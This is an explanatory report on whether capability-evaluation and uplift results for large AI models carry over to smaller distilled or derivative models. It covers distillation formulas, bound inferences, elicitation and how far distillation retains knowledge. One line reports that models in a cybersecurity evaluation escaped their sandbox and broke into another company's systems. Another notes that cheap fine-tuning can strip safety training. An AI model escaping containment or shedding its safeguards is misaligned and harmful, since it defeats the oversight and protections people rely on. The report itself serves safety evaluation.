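# Carrying capability evaluation results from large AI models over to smaller distilled models

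## Distilled models, capability evaluations and uplift studies

Developers of large AI models usually offer them in several sizes. The smaller models are faster and cheaper to run, and many gained some of their abilities from the largest through a kind of training called distillation. Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. The most thorough of these tests need human participants and can take months, so developers have good reason to run them only on the largest model.

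When a large model has passed or failed a dangerous-capability test and a smaller model made from it is about to be released, someone must decide whether to test the smaller model too or rely on the large model's result. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) records one such decision. The company had assessed its larger model, Gemini 3 Pro, and found it below every capability level that its safety policy treats as critical. It reasoned that Flash, as the less capable model, was unlikely to reach those levels either, and it relied on the Pro results. Gemini 3 Pro served as the reference model, the fully evaluated model whose results a developer applies to another. This reasoning depends on assumptions about both models and the tests, and how the developer made the smaller model matters a good deal.

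### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs or output probabilities of another, the teacher. *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes distillation inside a company or under a permissive licence from distillation by outsiders who copy a model's abilities without permission.

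Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, set out the standard form for models that sort inputs into classes. Such a model computes a score zᵢ for each possible answer i and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher value flattens the distribution, giving unlikely answers more weight. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher that, given a picture of a cat, assigns 0.72 to "cat", 0.20 to "fox", 0.06 to "dog" and 0.02 to "rabbit". If those are the values at T = 1, then T = 2 turns them into roughly 0.50, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.08. From a plain label, the student would learn only that the picture shows a cat. From the teacher's probabilities, or soft targets, it can also learn that this cat looks more like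 a fox than like a rabbit, and so learn something about how the teacher generalises.

Training then runs as follows:

1. The developer feeds a collection of inputs, the transfer set, to the teacher and records its probabilities p at a raised temperature.
2. The student computes its own probabilities q for the same inputs at the same temperature.
3. The training procedure adjusts the student's weights to reduce a loss, which measures how far the student is from its targets.
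4. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

Where the correct labels y are available, the loss has two parts:

L = α · T² · H(p, q) + (1 − α) · H(y, q₁)

Here q₁ is the student's probabilities at T = 1, and H(a, b) = −Σ aᵢ log bᵢ is the cross-entropy, which is large when b gives low probability to outcomes that are likely under a. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between imitating the teacher and getting the right answer. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with much less weight on the correct labels than on imitating the teacher. The training signal from soft targets shrinks in proportion to 1/T², so the factor T² keeps a change of temperature from upsetting the balance. Fang and colleagues write the imitation term as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which has the same effect on the student's training because it differs from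 the cross-entropy only by an amount that depends on the teacher alone.

Both terms measure agreement only on the transfer set. A low loss is therefore not direct evidence about the student's knowledge of a subject such as toxicology unless the transfer set covered that subject.

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The teacher can therefore supply a full distribution for every position in the training text. Google's *Gemma 2* (2024), a report on a family of openly available models, gives the student's objective as minimising the sum over tokens x of −P_T(x | context) · log P_S(x | context), where P_T is the teacher's probability and P_S the student's. Full distributions take up a lot of storage. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that, for the Gemini 2.5 models, Google's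 Gemini Team approximated each distribution with only k tokens, which still multiplied the storage by k. Ordinary fine-tuning on text is the limiting case. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) points out that its target puts all the weight on the token that actually comes next.

A developer can also distill a model without the teacher's probabilities. The teacher writes answers to a large number of prompts, and the student trains on those answers as it would on any other text. Outsiders can attempt this too, because it requires only the teacher's written output. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and the training text can include that trace. Fang and colleagues describe a loss for this case with one term for the trace and another for the final answer.

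The best-known students of this kind come from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained a large reasoning model, R1, mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for its successes. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek made the smaller R1 models by training existing Qwen and Llama models, including ones with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on R1's outputs instead of running reinforcement learning on each. It used about 800,000 samples for the Qwen students. The students got their long reasoning from R1, but they started from weights that other companies had trained on other data, and testing R1 does not show what the students inherited from those weights.

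During training, the student usually continues text that the teacher or the dataset supplied, but in use it continues its own, which matters for long tasks. Fang and colleagues note that an early mistake then changes the context for everything after it, so errors can accumulate in a way that the training loss did not measure.

### Other ways to make a smaller model

Distillation is one way to produce a derivative model, meaning any model made from another. Pruning removes weights or whole layers from the large model, usually with some retraining to recover lost performance. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory but reduces precision. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its weights but not its size, for instance to specialise it in medicine or remove its refusals. Developers combine these methods, for example by pruning a model, distilling the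 original into what remains, and quantising the result.

A small model can also share a family name with a large one without deriving from it in any of these ways. The developer trains this sibling model from scratch, on similar data and with similar methods. The sibling receives neither weights nor outputs from the large model, so arguments that a student model's knowledge is limited to its teacher's do not apply.

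Release documents often leave open which route the developer took. The Gemini Team stated that Gemini 2.5 models of Flash size and below use distillation. For Gemini 3 Flash, Google DeepMind wrote only that it is "based on" Gemini 3 Pro, and the model card doesn't mention distillation. Google may well have distilled the model, given its earlier practice, but the phrase alone doesn't establish that, because the company also uses it for other relations between models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes that model as based on Gemini 3 Flash, an earlier model of the same class, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* describes that model as based on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) describes an image-generation model that is also "based on" Gemini 3 Flash.

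The label "mini" is no more informative about whether a model was distilled. When OpenAI launched o1-mini in 2024, it described a smaller model that was first trained with an emphasis on science and mathematics, then put through the same reinforcement learning as the larger o1. This suggests that o1-mini was not distilled from o1, though it does not rule out some use of o1's outputs in training. In OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, "mini" and "nano" are labels for size and speed. Anyone who wants to apply a larger model's results to a smaller one on the grounds of distillation needs the developer's confirmation that distillation took place.

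### What capability evaluations test

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do at its best, rather than what it tends to do. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written in 2026 by Carter Musheno, an intern at the Washington think tank, describes a dangerous-capability evaluation as a test of what a model enables a particular actor to accomplish beyond what that actor could already do. On this view, an evaluator has to specify the harmful outcome, the actor, the actor's starting resources and the obstacle the model might remove, since a model that explains uranium enrichment well still doesn't supply the centrifuges.

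Developers use several kinds of test, which vary widely in cost. The cheapest are sets of questions with multiple-choice or short answers that a program can mark. Writing good questions on virology or network security takes expert time, but running a finished set on another model costs little more than the computation.

Agent tasks are more expensive. The model receives a goal and works towards it through many steps, for example by searching a practice network for a weakness and exploiting it. It needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The evaluator has to build the environment, run each task several times because outcomes vary, and keep the environment isolated, though isolation can fail. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into the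 systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model over hours or days and try to get dangerous help from it. They can follow up a half-correct answer, which a fixed question set cannot do, and they can judge whether a plan would work. Their time is expensive, and their judgements are hard to reproduce exactly on a second model. Red-teamers also often test a model's safeguards, which is separate from testing its capabilities, because a model that refuses to help may still be able to.

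The most expensive tests are controlled studies with human participants. They measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than with a baseline such as internet search. Researchers randomly assign participants to use the model or the baseline, give both groups the same task, and compare the outcomes. In the simplest case, uplift is the success rate with the model minus the success rate without it. The task may be limited to writing a laboratory protocol, or it may include laboratory work with real materials. CSIS mentions a trial of the second kind with 153 participants. These studies come closest to measuring how much a model helps in practice, because the results reflect users' misunderstandings and practical mistakes as well as the model's knowledge. However, the results are specific to the participants and the version of the model they used.

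### Elicitation and thresholds

The same model can do well or badly on the same test, depending on how the evaluator sets it up. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computation that an evaluator uses to bring out a model's best performance. CSIS lists prompts, tools, scaffolds, time and the user's expertise among the things that change results substantially. More computation alone can raise scores. When the Gemini Team let its 2.5 models spend more tokens on reasoning before they answered, their accuracy on mathematics, programming and science questions went up. A low score after weak elicitation is therefore weak evidence of what the model could do with better elicitation. Elicitation also affects comparisons between a large model and a small one, because a scaffold tuned to the large model may suit the small one poorly.

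Developers decide how to act on a result by comparing it with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which their policy requires further safeguards. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. OpenAI's policy has a level called "High". According to the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, GPT-5.5 Instant was the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and the company applied the corresponding safeguards.

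An alert threshold is set below a capability threshold to warn that a model may be close to reaching it. This is useful when a developer relies on results from another model. Earlier models in the Gemini 3 series had reached the alert threshold for cyber capability, so Google DeepMind ran additional cyber tests on Gemini 3.5 Flash, which stayed below the critical level. In the other areas, it used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the reference model and relied on those results, although 3.1 Pro is not the model that 3.5 Flash is "based on".

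### Whether to test again

Testing every small model in full would be a heavy burden. The GPT-5 system card alone lists five models, including two minis and a nano, not counting quantised copies or later updates. Question sets could cover all of them cheaply, but an uplift study would need new participants for each model, since people who have done the task once are no longer novices, and the next version might be out before the analysis was finished. Testing a model that is very probably harmless would also take money and expert time away from testing one that may not be.

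Skipping the test can still lead to errors in either direction. If the large model crossed a threshold and the developer assumes that the small one does too, legitimate users may face restrictions on a model that could not have done the harm. It is more dangerous to assume wrongly that the small model is below a threshold because the large one is. The small model may be newer or have had extra training in the area of concern. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, scored above its reference model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on several of the coding and agent benchmarks that Google DeepMind published. A small model is also cheap to run, so a malicious user can afford many more attempts with it. And if the developer has published the weights, it cannot recall them once someone discovers that the large model's result did not apply.

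## The reasoning that carries a result from a large model to a small one

Google DeepMind argued that it could rely on the Gemini 3 Pro results for Flash because Pro was below every critical level and Flash was less capable than Pro. This argument also requires the large model's result to be far enough below the threshold.

### The upper-bound inference

Let R(M) be the probability that a given group of users, with given tools and a given budget, succeeds at a risky task with the help of model M. Let t be the capability threshold, written as a success rate. Suppose evaluators have shown that R(teacher) is at most b, and the developer has grounds to believe that the student beats the teacher by at most d. Then

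R(student) ≤ R(teacher) + d ≤ b + d

and the student is below the threshold if b + d < t. This is the upper-bound inference. If b + d equals or exceeds t, the student may still be below the threshold, but the teacher's result cannot establish that.

If the threshold is 20% and the teacher's 95% upper confidence bound is 14%, the student may exceed the teacher by less than 6 points. With a bound of 19%, the allowance would be less than 1 point. An evaluator would get a bound of roughly 14% from 20 independent attempts that all failed, because a model with a true success rate of 14% would fail all 20 only about 5% of the time. Developers who say that a student is "no more capable" than its teacher are setting d to zero, which also needs evidence. If that evidence is a second 95% bound, the guaranteed confidence in the conclusion drops to 90%, because either bound could be wrong.

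The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes the industry's version of this reasoning, which it calls "relative capability assessment". A developer might check, for example, whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a reference model it has already judged safe enough to release. If the reference model is far below the threshold for a dangerous capability, the Forum considers modest gains over it acceptable, because the new model would still be well below the threshold even if the measurement error were large. Near the threshold, a small benchmark gain could be real progress towards the dangerous capability.

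R also depends on the budget, and on whether it is set as a number of attempts or a sum of money. Suppose the teacher succeeds in 3% of attempts, the student succeeds in 2%, and the student costs a tenth as much to run. Five attempts with the teacher give a 14% chance of at least one success. The same money pays for 50 attempts with the student, which give a 64% chance. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the user can recognise a success. These assumptions are realistic for some computer break-ins but much less so for growing a pathogen. Where they hold, comparing success rates per attempt ranks the teacher above the student, even though the student is more likely to succeed for the same money.

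The upper-bound inference builds on an inability argument, the claim that a model is too weak to cause serious harm. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the usual steps. A red team identifies strategies that could lead to unacceptable outcomes and designs proxy tasks that any model capable of those strategies could do. The developer then shows that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning for them. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), evaluators convert each task result into a probability that the model can do the task, then combine the probabilities into one overall figure.

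A developer that carries the result over takes on the teacher's whole inability argument and adds a comparison with the student. It therefore relies on four premises:

1. The evaluators brought out the teacher's best performance.
2. The student is no better than the teacher, beyond the allowance d, at the abilities the task needs. A lower average is not enough.
3. Users, tools, safeguards and access are the same for both models.
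4. The threat scenario is the same for both models.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including that elicitation was adequate and threat modelling was complete. They think developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well.

### The teacher's best performance

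The premise about elicitation would be false if a better scaffold, further fine-tuning or more computation raised the teacher above b, or if the teacher turned out to have refused questions it could have answered. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, says that a capability claim without its elicitation set-up is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) objects more broadly that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities at all. Taken literally, this rules out every value of b. But it also undermines testing the student directly, because the student's failures would again show only that nobody had yet found a way to make it succeed. The objection therefore supports wide safety margins more than it supports testing the student.

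Good elicitation takes a lot of resources, which is a reason to carry results over. The Frontier Model Forum recommends, among other practices, testing a version of the model with few refusals, fine-tuning it further for the capability of concern, and working with the teams that handled the later stages of its training. A developer with the resources to do all this for only one model may well learn more by doing it on the largest than by running a hurried test on each of five.

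The teacher's result becomes less reliable over time, however, because prompting strategies and tools improve after a release, and users may later get a model to do things that evaluators could not. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists such improvements among the open questions for inability arguments. If a student is released six months after its teacher, its users have six months of improvements in these methods. The developer then needs to rerun at least part of the teacher's test with the improved methods, or test the student with them directly.

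### The abilities the task needs

A student can be worse than its teacher on average and still be better at a particular task. Suppose a task has three independent steps, all of which must succeed, and the teacher completes them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The teacher then completes the task 8% of the time. A student with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.45 is weaker on two of the three steps and slightly weaker on average, but it completes the task 22% of the time, which is above the 20% threshold. The premise therefore fails if the student improves enough on whatever limited the teacher.

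Such cases seem to be unusual, because a model that scores well on one benchmark tends to score well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes a factor analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks, in which a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and its index of general capability, though it computes the index from those same benchmarks. The best argument for carrying a result over is therefore that a student that scores clearly below its teacher on benchmarks in general will usually score below it on the dangerous task too.

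This reasoning has limits, some of which appear in the same data. The lowest of Epoch AI's correlations was 0.46, and the organisation cautions that the values depend on the range of models in the sample. A correlation across models of very different sizes and ages is weaker evidence about two models from one family. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) rates each model with a single number that predicts benchmark scores well, but acknowledges that a model can be ahead in coding and behind in image tasks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second dimension in such data, which was borderline significant and seemed to separate models that are good at agent tasks but poor at vision and perhaps mathematics. A student model with that profile could have an unremarkable average score and still be good at hacking.

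Measured capability is a better guide than size alone. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) sorted benchmark performance into eight skills and concluded that extra parameters improved performance little on seven of them. It found that the fit between a model's training data, its architecture and the skill mattered more. The analysis included older models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and the T0 family, so the exact pattern may not hold for current ones.

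Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews how well performance can be predicted from training computation. One study it cites forecast the average error on 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point, using a twentieth of the predicted model's computation. Another extrapolated scores on two broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computation and was off by up to 20 points. Individual tasks were often even harder to predict. These studies concern scaling rather than distillation, but an error of 20 points on the risky task would be more than three times the allowance in the example above.

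More than one route can also lead to the same harm. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* treats a model as posing a risk if it meets any one of several sets of requirements. A student could fail on the teacher's best route but succeed on another, so a comparison needs to cover the abilities each route requires.

Developers can make that comparison on tests from the domain in question. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a new coding model with three openly available models on chemistry and biology tests and finds that it performs at or below their level. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, has a similar rule for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Their scores on all lightweight benchmarks, both general and risk-specific, must be no higher than the reference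 model's, apart from negligible or immaterial differences. METR, which evaluates AI models, has a template policy for models behind the frontier that also requires the developer not to have trained the model specially on chemical or biological data.

Even when the comparison is favourable, the sign of d is much easier to establish than its size, because benchmark scores and real-world capability are measured in different units. A six-point difference on a virology question set does not mean a six-point difference in laboratory success, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that nobody can yet reliably predict how a given benchmark gain translates into real-world capability.

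### Users, tools, safeguards and access

The teacher's bound applies only to the conditions of its test. A bound from a study of novices without internet access does not cover trained biologists with a search tool. The bound therefore does not carry over to a student that has a tool the teacher lacked in the test, or that is open to more skilled users than those in the test.

Whether the student needs safeguards depends on why the developer considered the teacher safe. If the teacher was too weak to do harm even without refusals or filters, the student does not need them either. If the teacher was capable of harm and its safeguards made it acceptable, the student needs safeguards that work equally well, and a capability score does not measure how well they work. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, distinguishes capability, which is a potential for harm, from actual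 harm, which also depends on the deployment environment, the user's intent and any filtering of the output.

The student's conditions differ most clearly from the teacher's when the student's weights are published. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites research in which a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computation were enough to remove safety training. A company that offers fine-tuning through its own service can detect such an attack and cut off the customer, but it can do neither once the weights are public. Results from a teacher tested with its refusals in place therefore provide almost no evidence about an open-weight student.

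A developer that serves both models through the same interface, with the same filters and monitoring, can confirm much of this premise from its deployment plan. But the student may not have learned the refusals that were trained into the large model, so the developer needs to test the student for them, though a short test may be enough.

### The threat scenario

The teacher's evaluators had particular kinds of attack in mind. A student that can run on an ordinary laptop, where no provider can monitor it, makes other kinds possible, and so does a new type of input. The Frontier Model Forum says that a modality that could help with laboratory work may call for a thorough assessment, even if the model scores below the frontier on general benchmarks. It says other new features, such as a longer context window, may need no extra testing if they add little to what an attacker could already do.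 It also warns that attackers can combine models with complementary strengths, a risk that testing one model in isolation would miss.

Experts can check this premise with little effort because they don't need to run either model, which favours carrying the result over when the student simply replaces the teacher in the same product. If the premise fails, testing the student directly helps little, because a developer who reuses the teacher's old tests will also miss the new scenario. Someone has to describe that scenario before the developer can test for it.

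### The lower-bound inference

Sometimes the teacher turns out to have the dangerous capability, and the question becomes whether the student has it too. Let a be a lower bound on R(teacher), and let g be the most the student could have lost. Then

R(student) ≥ R(teacher) − g ≥ a − g

and the student reaches the threshold if a − g ≥ t. With t at 20% and a at 32%, the conclusion holds as long as the student has lost no more than 12 points.

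This lower-bound inference is weaker because little limits g. A developer has general reasons to expect d to be around zero or negative, since the student is smaller and learned from the teacher. Those reasons also predict some loss, but they don't limit its size. For example, if the developer kept virology out of the transfer set, the student could keep most of the teacher's general ability but very little of its knowledge of virology.

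| Teacher's result | What follows for the student | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound b is below t | Below t if it beats the teacher by less than t − b | Comparison on the abilities the task needs |
| a is below t and b is above it | Unknown, unless the student is weaker by more than b − t | More data on the teacher, or a test of the student |
| Lower bound a is above t | At or above t if it lost no more than a − t, below t if it lost more than b − t, otherwise unknown | A test of the student |

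A weak inference can still be a good reason for caution. A developer has reason to give the student the teacher's safeguards if it cannot rule out that the student is dangerous. The inference is much less useful to someone who needs the student to have the capability, such as a security team that wants to use a small model instead of a large one to find vulnerabilities.

### The retention assumption

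Distillation research has its own version of the lower-bound inference, usually unstated. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, calls it the retention assumption. Let m be the main score in a distillation study, such as accuracy or the share of programming problems solved. The study reports that the student S roughly matches the teacher T, or m(S) ≈ m(T). Let c₁ to cₖ be other capabilities that matter in use but that m does not directly measure. The retention assumption is that

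m(S) ≈ m(T) ⇒ cᵢ(S) ≈ cᵢ(T) for every relevant i

Wang objects that the implication does not hold. Two models can get the same score but fail on different inputs, use tools differently, or decline to answer in different cases.

The training process does not close the gap either, because it does not directly constrain behaviour that the developer did not record from the teacher or that the transfer set does not cover. Wang calls this a lossy projection. Just as two different solids can cast the same shadow, a student can match the teacher on everything the developer recorded and still differ elsewhere.

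To measure a difference of this kind, Wang defines the off-metric loss for a capability c:

Δ_c = the average, over inputs x from D_c, of dist(φ_c(T, x), φ_c(S, x))

D_c is a set of inputs on which the capability matters, φ_c is something observable that stands in for it, and dist measures how far apart the two models are. For calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, D_c might consist of ambiguous questions and φ_c might be the stated confidence. A student can have m(S) ≈ m(T) and a large Δ_c at the same time. Wang catalogues nine types of loss:

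| Type of loss | What the main score may still show | What the student may have lost |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive distribution | The right top answer | The teacher's probabilities for alternatives |
| Representations and relations | Similar output | Internal features and attention patterns |
| Capability boundary | Good average accuracy | Reliability on unusual or hostile inputs and across subgroups |
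| Privacy and memorisation | Usefulness on the task | The teacher's pattern of what it memorises and leaks |
| Calibration and abstention | Correct answers when it must answer | Reliable confidence and knowing when to decline |
| Process and stability | A correct final answer with plausible reasoning | Self-checking and recovery from its own errors |
| Grounding and provenance | Text that looks factual | Sound choice of evidence and accurate citation |
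| Safety boundary | A good overall safety score | Resistance to jailbreaks and a sensible line between refusing and helping |
| Long tail and diversity | Common patterns | Rare cases and minority classes |

Wang compiled the catalogue from earlier studies and ran no new experiments. The most striking figures come from MetaCompress, a test of distilled code models, which found that performance under adversarial attack dropped by up to 285% more than the teacher's, and that behaviour differed by up to 62% in ways accuracy scores had missed. Both figures are worst cases from a single field. An appendix sorts 50 works by the kind of evidence they provide, but Wang does not present it as a systematic survey, so the paper shows that such losses occur but not how often.

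The losses in the table can make a student either less or more dangerous. A student that recovers poorly from its own mistakes is less useful for a long attack, while one that has lost the teacher's resistance to jailbreaks is easier to misuse. The upper-bound inference has the same weakness as the inference from equal scores, because a lower score does not show that the student is weaker at an ability the test did not measure. Wang accepts that students sometimes outperform their teachers.

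Wang's remedy is a short Distillation Loss Statement to accompany each student. It would say:

- what the student is for and under what conditions people will use it
- which main score supports the claim of success
- which other capabilities of the teacher matter for that use
- which signals from the teacher the developer used to preserve them
- on which difficult inputs the developer tested them
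- where the student differs from the teacher, and which relevant losses nobody measured
- which differences are acceptable or intended, and why
- what users and reviewers should conclude

For a small coding agent, the difficult inputs might include ambiguous specifications and hidden tests, and the teacher's signals might include both its failed and its successful patches.

Wang accepts that everyone knows distillation loses something, but sees this as a reason to name the losses that matter. Wang says that a brief statement is enough for a narrow, low-risk use, and that a developer without access to the teacher's internals can still compare behaviour, for instance through repeated samples or refusals. Some may object that measurement would be costly and inconsistent, and Wang replies that the statement fixes only the questions and leaves acceptable levels to each context. That flexibility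 is also a weakness, since a developer could fill in every line and call any loss acceptable. A safety evaluator would also want a line on dangerous abilities at which the student outperforms the teacher.

### The cost of testing the student directly

The Frontier Model Forum estimates that benchmark comparisons take days. Bottleneck assessments, which test for a specific ability that experts think attackers lack and need to succeed, take from a few days to a couple of weeks for models near a threshold. Simulations of a whole attack are so demanding that the Forum doubts they are feasible, or even informative, for every model. It suggests running them periodically and applying the findings to representative models. The EU's Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations and lists a doctorate or comparable experience among the qualifications expected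 of evaluators. At 20 days per model, a single team evaluating the five models in the GPT-5 system card one after another would need 100 business days.

This is a strong argument against repeating every test on every student, but it doesn't justify skipping tests altogether. The premise that the student is weaker at the necessary abilities is open to doubt, and question sets can check much of it with little effort. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) provides for lighter evaluations even of models that qualify as similarly safe or safer. Missing a dangerous capability is also worse than running an unnecessary test, which is why, according to the Frontier Model Forum, developers may prefer to send too many models for further assessment.

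Benchmark comparisons are not enough when the teacher's bound is close to the threshold. If the bound is 19% and the threshold is 20%, the developer would have to show that the student's advantage on the risky task, d, is less than 1 percentage point, and success rates can't be predicted that precisely from benchmark scores. If the task runs entirely on a computer, testing the student on it directly is simpler. Twenty failures in 20 attempts would put the student's own bound at 14%, and the developer would not need to estimate d. But if every attempt needs a human participant, those 20 attempts amount to a new study.

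## Which abilities survive distillation and which shrink

A developer who applies a teacher model's evaluation result to its student has to show that the student is weaker at the abilities the risky task needs. This is easy to believe for some abilities, such as recalling obscure facts, because a smaller network can store fewer of them and the loss is fairly predictable. How well the student reasons, follows instructions or handles a new kind of task depends much more on its training examples, which the developer chooses.

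### Stored facts

A language model holds its factual knowledge in its weights, so the number of weights limits how much it can know. If a model has N parameters that each hold b bits, and an average fact takes h bits, the most facts it can store is

F = N · b / h

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), a preprint from the company Pine AI, cites earlier experiments in which models stored about 2 bits per parameter under ideal training, and others that found about 3.6 bits in GPT-style models. Storing an institution's founding year takes about 9 bits if the year is known only to fall within a span of some 500 years. At 2 bits per parameter, a teacher with 70 billion parameters can store 140 billion bits and a student with 8 billion can store 16 billion. Distillation can change what the student stores, but it doesn't increase the student's capacity.

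Li tested how knowledge varies with model size, using 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and leaving out any whose answers a model could work out. Across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count (R² = 0.91). Newer models did hardly any better than older ones of the same size. The improvement at a given size was 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with the 1.29 expected from progress on ordinary benchmarks. In 2023, researchers had found a similar linear relation for rare facts within a single model family.

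Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, looked at which facts go first. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, some with millions of publications and some with fewer than 50, and used an automated system to check the references. For the 16 models in the main analysis, which had between 1 and 405 billion parameters, the quality of recall followed

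quality = σ(α · log₁₀ P + β · log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation across four model families, and 74–94% within a family. On the steep part of the curve, a Llama model with a tenth of the parameters scored about 0.22 lower, and a topic with a tenth of the publications cost about 0.08.

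Smith and colleagues suggest that a network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the representations overlap and recalling one concept brings in noise from the others. The typical overlap shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions available for facts. A concept's signal grows with the number of times it appeared in training. A smaller network has more noise, so a concept must appear more often in training before the model can recall it. They offer this mechanism as a motivation for the formula and acknowledge that other explanations could fit the data.

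Neither study compares teachers with their own students, but both suggest that a student will lose obscure details before textbook material. Distillation should therefore reduce performance more on a dangerous task that depends on a rarely published laboratory trick than on one that depends on standard methods. But the storage limit applies only to the student's total knowledge. If an attacker needed 100,000 specialised facts of 50 bits each, then at 2 bits per parameter they would take up 2.5 million parameters, or 0.03% of an 8-billion-parameter student. A developer who put enough virology into the transfer set could produce a student with about as much knowledge of virology as its teacher but much less knowledge overall.

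Speed and price are also poor guides to a model's knowledge. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which are faster and cheaper to run than their total size suggests because they use only some of their weights for each token. Li found that the total number of parameters predicted the knowledge of such models better than the number used for each token (R² of 0.67 against 0.41).

A model can fail to produce a fact because it never stored the fact or because it can't recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) measures these failures separately in 13 models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% directly, or 11–12% when they reasoned first. In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), reasoning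 raised the chance that at least one of several attempts would produce the right fact for every model and dataset, and the less capable models gained more. An evaluator who tests a student without reasoning will therefore tend to overestimate how much knowledge the student has lost, although reasoning can't recover a fact that the student never stored.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Reasoning takes up less of a model's capacity than facts because one procedure can solve many problems. A model that has learned to solve simultaneous equations doesn't need to store the solution to each pair. Li thinks this is why small models keep catching up on reasoning tests, and mentions the claim that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on broad benchmarks. That comparison reflects three years of progress, so it is little help in judging a student released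 only a few months after its teacher.

Within one generation, larger models still score much higher after distillation. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained six sizes of Qwen2.5 on the same set of long reasoning traces. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, then averaged 14.8% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.3% for the 3-billion model, 48.9% for the 7-billion model and 73.0% for the 32-billion model. The models differed in mathematical ability before this training, so these figures don't isolate what each learned from the teacher.

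### The capacity gap

The capacity gap is the claim that a student can end up worse with a much stronger teacher than with a weaker one, because it can't reproduce what the stronger teacher does. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) cites reports of this effect going back to 2016, for students trained on a teacher's output probabilities.

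*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives a formula that estimates the student's loss from four quantities:

L_S ≈ L_S(N_S, D_S, N_T, D_T)

N_S and N_T are the parameter counts of the student and the teacher, D_S is the number of tokens used for distillation, and D_T is the number used to train the teacher. In the experiments behind the formula, improving the teacher eventually made the student worse. The student's probabilities also moved further from the teacher's as the teacher improved. The formula predicts an average over ordinary text, so a developer can't use it to find out which abilities the student lost.

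Li and colleagues found a similar effect with reasoning traces. They trained ten Qwen and Llama students on different teachers' solutions to 7,500 problems from the mathematics dataset MATH. They first compared a large teacher, Qwen2.5-72B, with a small one, Qwen2.5-3B. They also compared QwQ-32B, which writes long traces in which it reconsiders its own steps, with Qwen2.5-32B, which writes short ones. The table gives the differences in the students' average scores on the five benchmarks, in percentage points.

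| Student | Long traces minus short traces | Large teacher minus small teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +4.9 | +3.0 |
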